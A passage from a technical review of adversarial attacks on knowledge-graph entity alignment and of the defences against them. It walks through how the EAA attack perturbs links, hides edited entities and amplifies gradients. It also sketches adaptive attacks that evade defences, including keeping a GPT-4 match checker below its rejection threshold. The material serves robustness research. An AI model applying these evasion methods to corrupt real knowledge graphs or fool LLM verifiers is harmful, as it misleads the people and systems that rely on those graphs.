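A GCN computes these embeddings from the adjacency matrices $A^1$ and $A^2$, so changing a link changes the loss. The attacker looks for altered matrices that make it as large as possible:

$$\max_{\hat{A}^1, \hat{A}^2} \mathcal{L} \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{A}^k - A^k| \le \Delta, \quad k = 1, 2$$

An adjacency matrix records that two entities are linked but not how. A triple also needs a relation, such as "located in" or "born in", and Zhang and colleagues don't explain which relation an added link receives. The choice matters because some aligners use relation types, and because someone might notice a nonsensical fact.

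### Hiding an entity among similar ones

The attack has a second aim, to make the edited entities hard to spot. Row $i$ of an adjacency matrix lists which entities are linked to entity $i$. EAA tries to edit an entity's row so that it resembles the rows of many other entities. To measure this, it uses a kernel density estimate, a standard way to estimate how crowded the data are around a given point. Zhang and colleagues had already used the technique against models that match ordinary graphs. For a row $x$ in a graph with $N$ entities, the density is

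$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{b_j} K\left(\frac{x_j - A_{ij}}{b_j}\right)$$

The kernel $K$ is largest when two entries agree and smaller when they differ. Each bandwidth $b_j$ controls how much a disagreement in position $j$ counts. The program starts with large bandwidths and shrinks each one as long as doing so changes the density by more than a threshold.

Suppose a village has two links, to a river and to its founder, and 100 other villages all link to the same county and the same state. With a bell-shaped kernel and all bandwidths equal to 1, each position where two rows differ multiplies the weight by about 0.61. The table omits constants shared by every pair of rows.

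| Links of the edited village | Changes made | Positions that differ from the others | Weight from the 100 villages |
|---|---|---|---|
| River, founder | 0 | 4 | 14 |
| County, founder | 2 | 2 | 37 |
| County, state | 4 | 0 | 100 |

After four changes, the village has the same neighbours as the other 100. A GCN then gives it an embedding close to theirs, unless their names or other starting features set them apart. The village's counterpart in the other graph now competes with up to 100 other entities to be ranked first. This crowding is related to hubness. Density therefore serves both aims, and EAA adds $f$ for each edited entity to the loss it maximises.

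The published formula would not run as written because it multiplies one factor for every entity in the graph, and the product becomes far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. The Chinese graph in the experiments has 66,469 entities. With the kernel from the example, each position where two rows agree contributes a factor of about 0.4, so the product falls below $10^{-26{,}000}$. A working program must rescale this term, and the choice of scale determines how strongly the attack favours hiding over damage.

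The formula also favours deletions. Most pairs of entities share no neighbours, so their rows differ in as many positions as the two entities have links in total. With equal bandwidths, removing a link from an entity brings its row closer to the rows of all entities with which it shares no neighbours. The densest region may therefore consist of entities with hardly any links.

### Choosing which links to change

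EAA updates each row with a version of PGD:

$$(A_i^1)^{t+1} = \Pi\left(\text{sign}\left(\text{ReLU}\left(\nabla_{A_i^1} \mathcal{L}_A\right)\right)\right)$$

$\mathcal{L}_A$ is the loss with the density terms added, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The expression inside the projection is therefore 1 wherever the gradient is positive and 0 elsewhere. It makes most sense as a proposed new row, with a link wherever a link would raise the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then limits the changes to $\varepsilon$ links per entity.

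The next table applies this to the French entity Ville_de_séquoia, with invented gradients and a few extra places.

| Possible link | Current entry | Gradient | Proposed entry | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comté_de_San_Mateo | 1 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Californie | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | No change |
| Paris | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lyon | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Seine | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | No change |

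With a budget of two, the attacker should delete the link to the county and add a link to Paris. The formula alone can't select these two changes, because taking the sign discards the sizes 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 and leaves all three proposals tied. A program has to store the sizes until it has chosen.

The published procedure takes the seed pairs one at a time and edits the links of both entities, but the tests count matches among the other known pairs. Damage to seed entities must therefore spread to the entities around them, either because a GCN recomputes each entity's embedding from its neighbours or because the model retrains on the altered seeds.

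### When the gradient vanishes

An alignment model that has learned a seed pair well gives the attacker very little gradient to work with. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{A_i^1} \log \sigma\left(\mathbf{e}_i^1 \cdot \mathbf{e}_j^2\right) = \left(1 - \sigma\left(\mathbf{e}_i^1 \cdot \mathbf{e}_j^2\right)\right) \mathbf{e}_j^2 \, J_i$$

where the Jacobian $J_i$ is a matrix of the rates at which the embedding changes as each possible link changes. If the inner product is 6, the first factor is $1 - \sigma(6)$, or about 0.0025.

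EAA multiplies both embeddings by a number $\alpha$ before it computes the gradient. This doesn't affect which candidate has the highest inner product, but it multiplies the inner product by $\alpha^2$ and changes the gradient to

$$\alpha^2 \left(1 - \sigma\left(\alpha^2 \, \mathbf{e}_i^1 \cdot \mathbf{e}_j^2\right)\right) \mathbf{e}_j^2 \, J_i$$

The table shows the factor in front of $\mathbf{e}_j^2 J_i$ for a pair whose original inner product is 6.

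| $\alpha$ | Scaled inner product | $1 - \sigma$ | Whole factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 0.00000000004 | 0.00000000015 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.182 | 0.046 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.407 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.485 | 0.005 |

Halving both embeddings makes the gradient about 18 times larger. Zhang and colleagues call the technique signal amplification, although here it works by shrinking the embeddings. Shrinking them too far weakens the gradient again, because $\alpha^2$ approaches zero.

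They combine two rules for choosing $\alpha$. The first is the inverse of the average singular value of the Jacobians. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors, so this rule keeps a signal at roughly the same strength as it passes back through the network. The second applies when $1 - \sigma$ is too small and sets

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{1}{c} \log \frac{d - \eta}{\eta}}$$

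where $c$ is the largest inner product with any entity in the other graph, $d$ is the length of the shortest embedding there and $\eta$ is the minimum signal the attacker wants. A theorem in the paper's appendix is meant to guarantee that minimum, but its proof mixes up embeddings before and after scaling. Take $c = 6$, $d = 3$ and $\eta = 0.45$. The rule gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.54, which makes $1 - \sigma$ equal to 0.15. The signal would reach 0.45 if the embedding still had length 3, but scaling has shortened it to 1.61, so the signal is only 0.24. Zhang (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Detection and Defense in Graph Alignment and Text-to-Image Generation*, the first author's doctoral dissertation, includes a companion attack that scales only one of the two vectors, which avoids this mistake.

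More basically, a larger gradient may not help at all. For a single seed pair, $\alpha$ multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same positive number, so the entries keep their signs and their ranking by size. An update that uses only the sign, or only the largest entries, would choose the same links at 0.0025 as at 0.046. The scaling can still matter if the program adds up several terms, such as the losses of different pairs and the densities, because it changes their relative weights. It can also matter at inner products of about 18 or more, where $\sigma$ rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so a program that computes $1 - \sigma$ directly gets a gradient of zero and can't choose any link. Zhang and colleagues don't report how large the inner products were in the models they attacked.

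### The graphs and the aligners

The experiments use DBP15K, whose graphs come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. The dataset's known matches come from links between Wikipedia articles on the same subject in different languages. With the usual 30% of matches as seeds, each language pair has 10,500 left for testing. The table gives the sizes that Zhang and colleagues report, and the last three columns are calculated from them. In the fifth column, each triple is counted once for each entity it connects.

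| Graph | Entities | Triples | Triples per entity | Link ends per entity | 5% of triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 66,469 | 153,929 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 7,696 |
| English, paired with Chinese | 98,125 | 237,674 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 11,884 |
| Japanese | 65,744 | 164,373 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 8,219 |
| English, paired with Japanese | 95,680 | 233,319 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 11,666 |
| French | 66,858 | 192,191 | 2.9 | 5.7 | 9,610 |
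| English, paired with French | 105,889 | 278,590 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 13,930 |

*Exploring and Evaluating Attributes, Values, and Structures for Entity Alignment* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2020) introduced AttrGNN, one of the aligners under attack, which uses facts such as a state's area as well as its links. It runs four separate networks, one starting from entity names, one from other text, one from numbers and one from the links alone. The version in these experiments averages their similarity scores. All four networks average each entity's features with those of its neighbours, so a false link affects all of them. As in link prediction, entities with few neighbours are the most exposed.

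AttrGNN doesn't train on the loss that EAA raises. It compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on their magnitude, so signal amplification can't affect AttrGNN's own loss. Amplification can help only if the attacker puts AttrGNN's embeddings into the general formula instead, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they did this.

The second aligner, RNM, compares the neighbours of two candidate entities and the relations that connect them. *Relation-Aware Neighborhood Matching Model for Entity Alignment* (2020) reports that RNM also aligns the relations, and that entity alignment and relation alignment improve each other over repeated rounds. Pei, Yu and colleagues (2020) designed the third aligner, *REA*, to cope with errors in the seed pairs.

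### What the attack did to accuracy

Zhang and colleagues compared EAA with seven earlier attacks, each changing 5% of the links. The table gives Hits@1 for AttrGNN and RNM. Two of the seven are text attacks, including "Inflection swaps."

| Languages | Aligner | Unaltered graphs | Inflection swaps | Strongest earlier attack | EAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | AttrGNN | 0.796 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.497 |
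| Chinese–English | RNM | 0.841 | 0.729 | 0.628 | 0.525 |
| Japanese–English | AttrGNN | 0.783 | 0.718 | 0.643 | 0.579 |
| Japanese–English | RNM | 0.872 | 0.755 | 0.691 | 0.618 |
| French–English | AttrGNN | 0.919 | 0.755 | 0.704 | 0.643 |
| French–English | RNM | 0.938 | 0.803 | 0.744 | 0.644 |

EAA gave the lowest score in every row. On the Chinese and English graphs, AttrGNN lost about 3,100 of its correct matches. If the 5% applies to each graph, the attacker made about 19,600 changes, or about six for every lost match. RNM lost more points than AttrGNN in all three language pairs, but it started higher, and the two lost nearly the same share of their original scores.

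The scores under EAA are lower than those from matching names alone. Liu and colleagues ignored the links and matched entities by comparing BERT embeddings of their names, which gave a Hits@1 of 0.604 on Chinese–English, 0.745 on Japanese–English and 0.874 on French–English. Someone who suspected such an attack could get better results by ignoring the graph than by running AttrGNN on it.

Names are so useful here partly because of how DBP15K was built. Liu and colleagues found that name matching alone could align 60% to 80% of its seed pairs, because the people who link Wikipedia articles across languages rely heavily on translated titles. Liu and colleagues recommend a harder test that uses the pairs with the least similar names. An attack on graph links might do more damage on that test, because an aligner can't rely on names, but Zhang and colleagues report only the ordinary test.

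They also ran EAA with some of its parts removed. Adding signal amplification to plain PGD lowered accuracy further in most tests. Density maximisation on its own also did well, and the full attack did best. They present these results as bar charts without printed values, so it is hard to judge how much each part contributes. The results fit their explanation that amplification restores lost gradients, but they would also fit if scaling merely changed the balance between the terms of the loss.

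Larger budgets did more harm. In Chinese–English tests that changed between 5% and 30% of links, Hits@1 fell quickly once the share passed 10%. It also fell as the budget per entity rose from one link to six. Raising the signal threshold $\eta$ strengthened the attack at first, but then the scores levelled off or recovered.

### How much of the damage needs a clever attack

The experiment's main weakness is that the tables have no row for random changes. Changing 5% of the links at random would do some harm. If the attacker deleted that many, an entity with five links would have a 23% chance of losing at least one, and a pair of matching entities with five links each would have a 40% chance of losing at least one between them. Without this control, we can't tell how much of EAA's damage comes from choosing links well and how much any 5% change would cause.

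Zhang and colleagues adapted the two text attacks, sememe swaps and inflection swaps, to replace one of the entities in a triple. Neither was built to use an alignment model's gradients, but on French–English the inflection attack still caused 59% of the drop that EAA caused in AttrGNN and 46% of the drop in RNM. On Chinese–English, the shares were 29% and 35%. These attacks aren't random, so they can't replace a proper control, but they suggest that fairly undirected changes account for a substantial part of the losses.

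The other comparisons also favour EAA, which leads the best rival in each row by 6 to 10 points, because none of the seven rivals was designed for alignment. They include CRIAGE and the attack by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues. The strongest rival on Chinese–English, RL-RR, uses reinforcement learning to distort a graph's meaning while preserving the performance of models that use it, which is nearly the opposite of the attacker's aim here. Even so, the drop it caused in AttrGNN was 78% as large as EAA's.

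The average lead is also smaller than stated. Zhang and colleagues report that EAA lowered Hits@1 by an average of 17.7%, 12.8% and 12.8% more than the other attacks on the three language pairs. These figures, which are percentage points, match the tables only if the scores on the unaltered graphs count as one of the "other attacks". Without those scores, the average leads are 16.2, 11.6 and 11.3 points.

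### Numbers that cannot be right

The MRR of 0.91 reported for AttrGNN on the unaltered French and English graphs is lower than its Hits@1, which is impossible. The error comes from Liu and colleagues, who reported a Hits@1 of 91.85% and an MRR of 0.910 when they introduced AttrGNN. All six of AttrGNN's scores on unaltered graphs match theirs after rounding.

This agreement suggests that Zhang and colleagues copied the scores and didn't run AttrGNN on the unaltered graphs, because a new run with a different random selection of seeds would be unlikely to reproduce every value. Liu and colleagues also count about 70,000 relation triples in the Chinese graph and 95,000 in the English one, less than half the numbers in the attack paper. If the "before" scores come from one version of DBP15K and the "after" scores from another, the attack doesn't account for all of the difference between them.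 The comparison between EAA and the other attacks would not have this problem if they all ran on the same version.

The attacked scores include a second impossible pair. For RNM under CRIAGE on French–English, the tables give a Hits@1 of 0.744 and an MRR of 0.873. The highest MRR possible with that Hits@1 is 0.872, and rounding doesn't explain the difference. CRIAGE is the strongest earlier attack in that row.

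Five of the MRR values are higher after an attack than before it, although Hits@1 fell each time. Under the sememe swaps, for example, AttrGNN's Hits@1 on Japanese–English fell from 0.783 to 0.724, but its MRR rose from 0.834 to 0.839. This could happen if an attack moved many correct answers from first place to second and raised others from far down the list, but it is an odd result for changes meant to do harm. Each table entry is a single value, and the tables don't show how much results vary between runs, so some of these MRR increases may be noise. A drop of 20 to 30 points in Hits@1 is too large to dismiss as noise, but differences of a few points between attacks are less certain.

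### Evasion or poisoning

Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the aligners on the altered graphs. Their procedure takes a trained model as input and computes the edits against it, which suggests an evasion attack. But they write that larger budgets do more harm because it is difficult to train a robust model under them, which makes sense only if training comes after the attack.

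Zhang's dissertation repeats the account of EAA, including the impossible MRR, without settling the question. It is clearer about the companion attack on network alignment, the task of matching nodes between ordinary graphs such as social networks. In that attack, the model trains on clean graphs, and the attacker can see its predictions and gradients. The two attacks share most of their method, so EAA is probably an evasion attack too.

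If the aligners kept their old parameters, the results may not hold for a company that retrains after each update of its graphs. Retraining could make the damage worse, because the model would learn misleading patterns from the edited seed entities, or reduce it, because the model might learn to rely more on names. An attack computed against fixed parameters does not show which effect would be stronger.

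### One perturbation on another aligner

EAA worked against all three aligners, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could work as a general attack on other aligners. The procedure needs the target's own embeddings, so each aligner presumably faced edits computed for it. The paper doesn't report whether the links chosen against AttrGNN also harmed RNM, or the reverse, so the experiments don't show whether an attacker without access to an aligner could compute effective edits on a surrogate model.

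The results for CRIAGE and the attack by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues come closer to perturbation transfer, because both attacks choose their edits using a link-prediction model. The attack by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues lowered AttrGNN's Hits@1 on Chinese–English from 0.796 to 0.603. If the edits came unchanged from a link-prediction model, they transferred from link prediction to entity alignment. But the paper doesn't describe how the two attacks were adapted. It also doesn't compare them with random edits, so the drop could be damage that any thousands of false or missing facts would cause.

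### Whether anyone would notice

An average entity has 4.6 to 5.7 links, so the two or three changes that Zhang and colleagues recommend affect between a third and two thirds of them. An editor who follows a particular town's page would probably notice the changes.

The 5% budget gives similar numbers. With 4,500 seed pairs, an attack that edits only seed entities, as the published procedure does, must make an average of 1.7 to 3.1 changes to each entity. The 30% results are harder to explain, because six changes to each of the 9,000 seed entities on Chinese–English would alter at most 54,000 links, about 14% of the total. The tests with larger budgets must have allowed more changes per entity or edited other entities too.

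The density term makes an entity's list of neighbours resemble those of other entities, which could defeat a program that looks for unusual patterns of links. It doesn't check whether the new facts are plausible, so the attack could place a French village in a Californian county if enough similar entities are there. A person who reads the facts, or a program that compares them with the previous day's version of the graph, could still find the changes. Zhang and colleagues did not test the edits on human readers or on a program designed to detect them, so "unnoticeable" describes the method's aim and not a measured result.

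### Attacks since 2021

Few attacks on entity alignment, if any, appear to have followed EAA. The closest recent work is on entity linking, a related task in which a model decides which entity in a knowledge graph a phrase refers to. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Foundation Models for Multimodal Entity Linking* (2025) tests PGD and other established attacks on entity linking models that use both text and images. A successful attack makes the model link a phrase to the wrong entity, without having to change the structure of two graphs.

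Research on aligners that use images has mostly studied missing data. *Towards Semantic Consistency* (2024) introduces an aligner called DESAlign and tests it on DBP15K with different shares of the images available. Its average lead over other models in Hits@1 ranged from 6.3% to 9.3%. Some of those models performed worse with more images, perhaps because having images for only half of the entities introduced noise for the rest. An attacker could also choose which images to remove or alter the ones that remain.

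Some newer aligners use a language model to review the matches that an embedding model proposes. The language model processes names and facts as text, so it might reject a match based on an absurd link, but an attacker could also try to mislead it by changing the wording. Published measurements of either effect are hard to find, and EAA's results on GCN aligners from 2020 can't be used to estimate them.

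## Defences for entity alignment and what they cover

An alignment model learns from seed pairs, the links in each graph and often entity names, and an attacker could corrupt any of these. A defence can detect bad data only by comparing it with other data that it assumes is correct. Existing defences differ in which data they check and which they assume is correct, so a defence that removes false seed pairs may do nothing about false links.

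### False seed pairs

Pei and colleagues designed the aligner REA to handle errors in the seed pairs. These errors arise when annotators match the wrong entities, or when an aligner adds its own mistaken matches to its training data. One false pair can spoil other matches, because pulling its two entities together also moves their neighbours. REA checks each pair against the structure of the two graphs.

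REA starts from a subset of seed pairs that people have verified. A GCN, which ignores relation types, learns embeddings from this subset. A second network, the generator, replaces one entity in a verified pair to make a false pair. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell the verified pairs from the false ones. The generator learns to pick false pairs that the discriminator classifies as true, so the discriminator's training examples get harder over time.

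For a pair with embeddings $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{y}$, the discriminator estimates the probability that the match is real:

$$D(x, y) = \sigma\left(f\left(\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y}\|_1\right)\right)$$

Here $f$ is a small neural network, and $\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y}\|_1$ is the distance between the embeddings, found by adding up the absolute differences at each position. Each unverified seed pair gets a trust score $T$, which is 1 if $D$ is at least 0.01 and 0 otherwise. REA therefore rejects a pair only when the discriminator is almost certain that it is false. Accepted pairs join the verified ones, and the GCN trains again on the loss

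$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,y)} T(x, y) \sum_{(x',y')} \max\left(0,\; \gamma + \|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y}\|_1 - \|\mathbf{x}' - \mathbf{y}'\|_1\right)$$

where $(x', y')$ is a deliberate mismatch and the margin $\gamma$ is 3. The loss asks each seed pair to be closer together than its mismatches by at least the margin. A correct seed pair at distance 1, compared with a mismatch at distance 3, adds 1 to the loss. A false seed pair at distance 7, compared with a mismatch at distance 4, would add 6, and training would go on pulling its entities together long after the correct pair had met the margin. A trust score of 0 removes that term.

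Pei and colleagues tested REA by replacing one entity at random in 40% of the seed pairs, which made 1,800 of the 4,500 seed pairs false on each DBP15K language pair. REA received 1,485 of the correct pairs as verified and had to classify the other 3,015. The table gives Hits@1, averaged over five runs. The last two datasets in it are larger and match DBpedia with two other knowledge graphs.

| Graphs | GCN-Align | MuGNN | REA without noise detection | REA |
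|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.223 | 0.274 | 0.235 | 0.289 |
| Japanese–English | 0.223 | 0.279 | 0.236 | 0.293 |
| French–English | 0.231 | 0.284 | 0.229 | 0.304 |
| DBpedia–Wikidata | 0.293 | 0.348 | 0.312 | 0.368 |
| DBpedia–YAGO3 | 0.354 | 0.401 | 0.352 | 0.426 |

Noise detection raised REA's score by 5.4 to 7.5 points. REA's lead over MuGNN, an aligner with a more powerful network but no noise detection, was at most 2.5 points.

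The detector worked well. Its reported precision and recall on Chinese–English imply that it accepted about 920 of the 1,215 unverified correct pairs and about 140 of the 1,800 false ones. This reduced the share of false pairs in the training data from 40% to about 5%, but also removed about 290 correct pairs. However, only REA was given a list of the 1,485 pairs known to be correct. Pei and colleagues don't report a comparison with an aligner trained on those pairs alone, which would have been useful.

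REA beat the other aligners when 20% to 60% of the seed pairs were false. At 10%, MuGNN and AlignEA did better. False pairs did less harm when the wrong entity was among the ten nearest to the right one. An attacker who chose plausible mismatches to get past the discriminator might therefore do less damage with each pair, but the false pairs in these experiments were sampled at random, not chosen for the harm they would do.

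### REA when the links are false

EAA, the structural attack, changes links but not seed pairs, so REA has no false pairs to find. Zhang and colleagues still tested REA because it was the only existing aligner built for robustness. The table compares the losses in Hits@1 for REA, AttrGNN and RNM when the attacker changed 5% of the links. The last column shows REA's lead over the better of the other two after the attack.

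| Languages | REA before | REA after | REA's drop (points) | AttrGNN's drop | RNM's drop | REA's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English | 0.792 | 0.538 | 25.4 | 29.9 | 31.6 | 1.3 |
| Japanese–English | 0.799 | 0.621 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 25.4 | 0.3 |
| French–English | 0.812 | 0.681 | 13.1 | 27.6 | 29.4 | 3.7 |

REA lost the fewest points and finished highest on all three language pairs, but its advantage is smaller in final scores than in points lost. On French–English, AttrGNN lost 14.5 points more than REA but finished only 3.8 points behind, because it had started 10.7 points higher. A user who expected no attack would do better with either of the other aligners on those graphs. Even under attack, REA's advantage is small, and its 0.3-point lead on Japanese–English could easily be noise.

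It is also unclear which version of REA these scores describe. Pei and colleagues used only the structure of the graphs, and their chart for Chinese–English shows no aligner above 0.40 even with 10% of the seed pairs false. Removing those false pairs is unlikely to raise REA's score to the 0.792 that Zhang and colleagues report for unaltered graphs. Zhang and colleagues may have given REA entity names as starting features, which many GCN aligners use. Names would improve the clean score and make the aligner depend less on links, so REA's trust scores may have contributed nothing to its smaller losses.

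The trust scores could make a structural attack worse. The discriminator scores a pair by the distance between its embeddings, and false links can push the embeddings of a correct pair apart. Pei and colleagues saw a mild form of this without an attacker, when REA rejected correct pairs because missing facts had left their embeddings far apart. REA retrained on an attacked graph might discard correct seed pairs and have fewer to learn from.

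### Repairing the links

A defence against false links can try to restore the original graph before alignment. Zhang's 2025 dissertation describes one such model, called adversarial perturbation elimination. The chapter describing it has the same title as a 2021 conference paper by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, *Robust Network Alignment via Attack Signal Scaling and Adversarial Perturbation Elimination*, so the work is older than the dissertation's date suggests.

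The defender starts with clean graphs and a trained aligner, attacks them, and pairs each altered row of the adjacency matrix with the original. The eliminator learns from these pairs to restore the clean row. The defender can then pass any suspect graph through the eliminator and give the result to the aligner, which needs no retraining. In principle the eliminator is an LSTM, a network that reads the row one entry at a time and predicts each clean entry from the ones before it, but the experiments used simpler three-layer networks with 500 hidden units.

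Training also rewards rows that are very close to the originals. If $x$ is the difference between a restored entry and the true one, the reward for that entry is

$$\tau(x) = \frac{4e^{-4x}}{(1 + e^{-4x})^2}$$

The reward is 1 for a correct entry and about 0.07 for an entry that is wrong by a whole link. The total reward is the product of the rewards for all entries, so two wrong links reduce it to about 0.005. The dissertation proves that a model that restored every row exactly would give the aligner the same loss as the clean graphs. That follows almost by definition, and it doesn't show that a trained model comes close.

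The table gives precision in per cent, averaged over three network aligners, with 5% of links altered. A correct match counts if it is among the first 30 candidates for a node, so the score is more lenient than Hits@1.

| Networks | Basic eliminator | With the closeness reward | Full model, trained on strong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet routing (AS) | 43.5 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
| Last.fm and LiveJournal (SNS) | 47.4 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
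| Co-authors (DBLP) | 24.8 | 27.9 | 30.4 |

Every part of the model helps, but the table has no row for attacked graphs without a defence, so it doesn't show how much of the damage the eliminator repaired. The dissertation reports average gains of 15.2%, 20.3% and 8.9% for the three aligners over "all other algorithms", but doesn't specify whether those algorithms include the undefended case.

The dissertation's abstract claims that its defences also protect entity alignment between knowledge graphs, but the dissertation doesn't test this. Its experiments on DBP15K cover only attacks. The charts that compare the eliminator with other defences use the AS and SNS networks, and the table adds DBLP, but none of these networks is a knowledge graph.

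The method might still work on knowledge graphs. One of the AS networks has 2.9 links per node, about as many as the DBP15K graphs, so sparsity alone should not prevent it. Relation types are a bigger obstacle, because the eliminator restores links but not their relations. Knowledge graphs also keep growing, so an eliminator that has learned to reproduce rows from an older version might remove a new, true fact as if an attacker had added it.

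### Names as a second source of evidence

Text-based aligners use names and links together, so that one can compensate for errors in the other, and don't try to repair those errors. ERAlign, the aligner in *Unsupervised Robust Cross-Lingual Entity Alignment via Neighbor Triple Matching* (Yoon, Kang and colleagues, 2025), needs no seed pairs, so an attacker has none to corrupt.

ERAlign translates the names of entities and relations, converts them to vectors and compares them across the two graphs. It combines the meaning of a name with its spelling, because translation often fails on proper nouns. For example, the Chinese name of the actor Leon Lai translates literally as "dawn". ERAlign then adjusts the score of each candidate match according to how well the neighbours match:

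$$S_n(i, j) = \lambda S_{n-1}(i, j) + (1 - \lambda) \sum w_{pq} \, S_{n-1}(i', j')$$

The sum covers each neighbour $i'$ of the first entity and $j'$ of the second. The weight $w_{pq}$ is larger when the relations $p$ and $q$ that lead to these neighbours also match, and the weights add to 1. Yoon and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and repeat the adjustment twice. The invented scores below show one round for an entity whose name is misspelled.

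| Candidate | Starting score | Weighted neighbour score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct entity | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Wrong entity with a similar name | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| The same wrong entity after an attacker adds matching links | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

The neighbours correct the spelling mistake, but they stop helping when an attacker makes the links support the same wrong answer.

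A fuller version, ERAlign++, then reviews the matches that look least reliable, about 20% of the total. It writes out the facts about each entity as text and uses a language model to compare it with the text for the top 20 candidates. It changes a match only if each entity is the other's best candidate. In one case, ERAlign had matched the Chinese entry for the Gan language with "Kam language". Comparing the facts about language family and region moved the correct entity, "Gan Chinese", from seventh place to first.

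On the unaltered graphs, ERAlign++ reached a Hits@1 of 0.947 for Chinese–English and 0.991 for French–English. To test how much it depends on the links, Yoon and colleagues randomly removed triples from one of the Chinese–English graphs. Removing 75% of them lowered Hits@1 only from 0.946 to 0.862. EAA lowered AttrGNN's score by 30 points by changing 5% of the links, but the two results are not directly comparable because false triples give the aligner evidence for the wrong match, while missing ones only deprive it of evidence. Yoon and colleagues also used graphs from a smaller version of DBP15K.

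Yoon and colleagues also added spelling errors, missing characters and extra characters to the names, at rates of up to 20%. ERAlign lost less accuracy than SEU, the aligner that supplies its starting scores, and the language-model review helped more as the noise increased. They present these results only as charts. Random misspellings rarely turn one entity's name into another's, so the test is weak evidence of how ERAlign would handle an attacker who gives a town the exact name of its neighbour.

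*RefineEA* (Munne, Rahman and Matsumoto, March 2026, not peer-reviewed) uses GPT-4 to check the matches that another aligner proposes. The program builds a short profile of each entity from its name, attributes, relations and any description, then asks GPT-4 whether the two profiles describe the same thing. If GPT-4 answers no, it also rates its certainty from 0 to 1, and the program rejects the match only if that rating reaches a threshold. Thresholds between 0.85 and 0.90 worked best.

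This check improved all five aligners on two pairs of graphs with very different structures. BERT-INT gained the most points, with its MRR rising from 0.607 to 0.807 on one pair and from 0.793 to 0.936 on the other. The weakest aligner was TEA-GNN, whose MRR rose only from 0.126 to 0.176 on the first pair, perhaps because the check cannot help much when most of the proposals are wrong.

GPT-4 also has background knowledge that editing the graph can't change, so it might resist both false links and false names for well-known entities. For an obscure village, it would have to rely mostly on the profile, which the attacker may have written. Munne and colleagues showed that the check corrects ordinary mistakes, but they didn't test it on graphs with deliberately added false names or facts.

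### An attacker who knows the defence

All these defences were tested only against random errors or attacks that took no account of them. An adaptive attack is designed against the defended model by an attacker who knows how the defence works. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, built adaptive attacks on seven popular defences for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. Most of the defences were little or no better than an undefended network, although earlier tests had made them look effective. Similarly, training on code-mixed sentences recovered much of the accuracy lost to old attacks but far less of the accuracy lost to new ones.

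The seven defences include GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN, the three that Zhang compared with the eliminator. Outperforming them is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed in 2021.

GCN-Jaccard deletes links between nodes that share too few neighbours. This rule makes sense in a social network, where friends tend to share friends. In the six-entity example from California, however, every link joins a town to the county, so linked entities never share a neighbour and GCN-Jaccard would delete every true link. A false link between the two towns would pass because both are linked to the county, so an attacker who knew the rule would add only links of that kind.

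GCN-SVD, a rival defence to the eliminator, keeps the broad patterns in an adjacency matrix and discards details that don't fit them. It tends to leave LowBlow's changes in place because they fit broad patterns. Zhang's tests of the eliminator used LowBlow, random changes and an earlier attack by the same team, but no attack designed to evade the eliminator.

Such an attack would not be hard to set up. If $C$ is the eliminator, a white-box attacker could look for altered rows that still do harm after the repair:

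$$\max_{\hat{A}_i^1, \hat{A}_j^2} \mathcal{L}\left(C(\hat{A}_i^1),\, C(\hat{A}_j^2)\right)$$

The eliminator is a neural network, so the attacker can compute gradients through it and the aligner together and use PGD within the same budget as before. The attack might fail if the eliminator restores nearly every altered row, but we would have to run the attack to find out.

REA and the text-based aligners have thresholds that an attacker could aim for. A false seed pair needs a score of only 0.01 from REA's discriminator to pass, so an attacker with a copy of the model could discard the candidates that score lower and submit the most harmful of the rest. ERAlign++ reviews a match if the aligner's confidence is low or if the adjustment for neighbours has changed its ranking of the candidates. These criteria separated ordinary errors from correct matches very well, but a false name supported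 by matching false links could produce a wrong match with high confidence and a stable ranking, which would escape review. RefineEA leaves the aligner's match in place when GPT-4's certainty is below 0.85, so an attacker who had already misled the aligner would need only a profile ambiguous enough to keep the certainty below that level.

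## Attacks on question answering and retrieval over knowledge graphs

Most people use a knowledge graph only through a program that answers questions from it. An attacker can interfere with this program by rewording the question, editing the graph, or editing the documents that software uses to build it.

### One question from start to finish

A common type of system answers a question like "What language do people speak in Michelle Bachelet's home country?" in four stages (example simplified from Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *RAG Safety*). Entity linking first finds the graph entity that the name refers to, here a former president of Chile. Subgraph retrieval then collects triples near that entity, because the whole graph is too large to process for each question.

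Many systems choose these triples with personalised PageRank. The method follows an imaginary walker who starts at the linked entity, moves along links at random and sometimes jumps back to the start. If $s$ marks the starting entities, $P$ holds the probability of each step and $\alpha$ is the probability of jumping back, the share of time that the walker spends at each entity is the solution of

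$$\pi = \alpha s + (1 - \alpha) P^\top \pi$$

The system keeps the entities with the largest shares. In this plain form, the calculation depends on which entities the question names but not on the rest of its wording.

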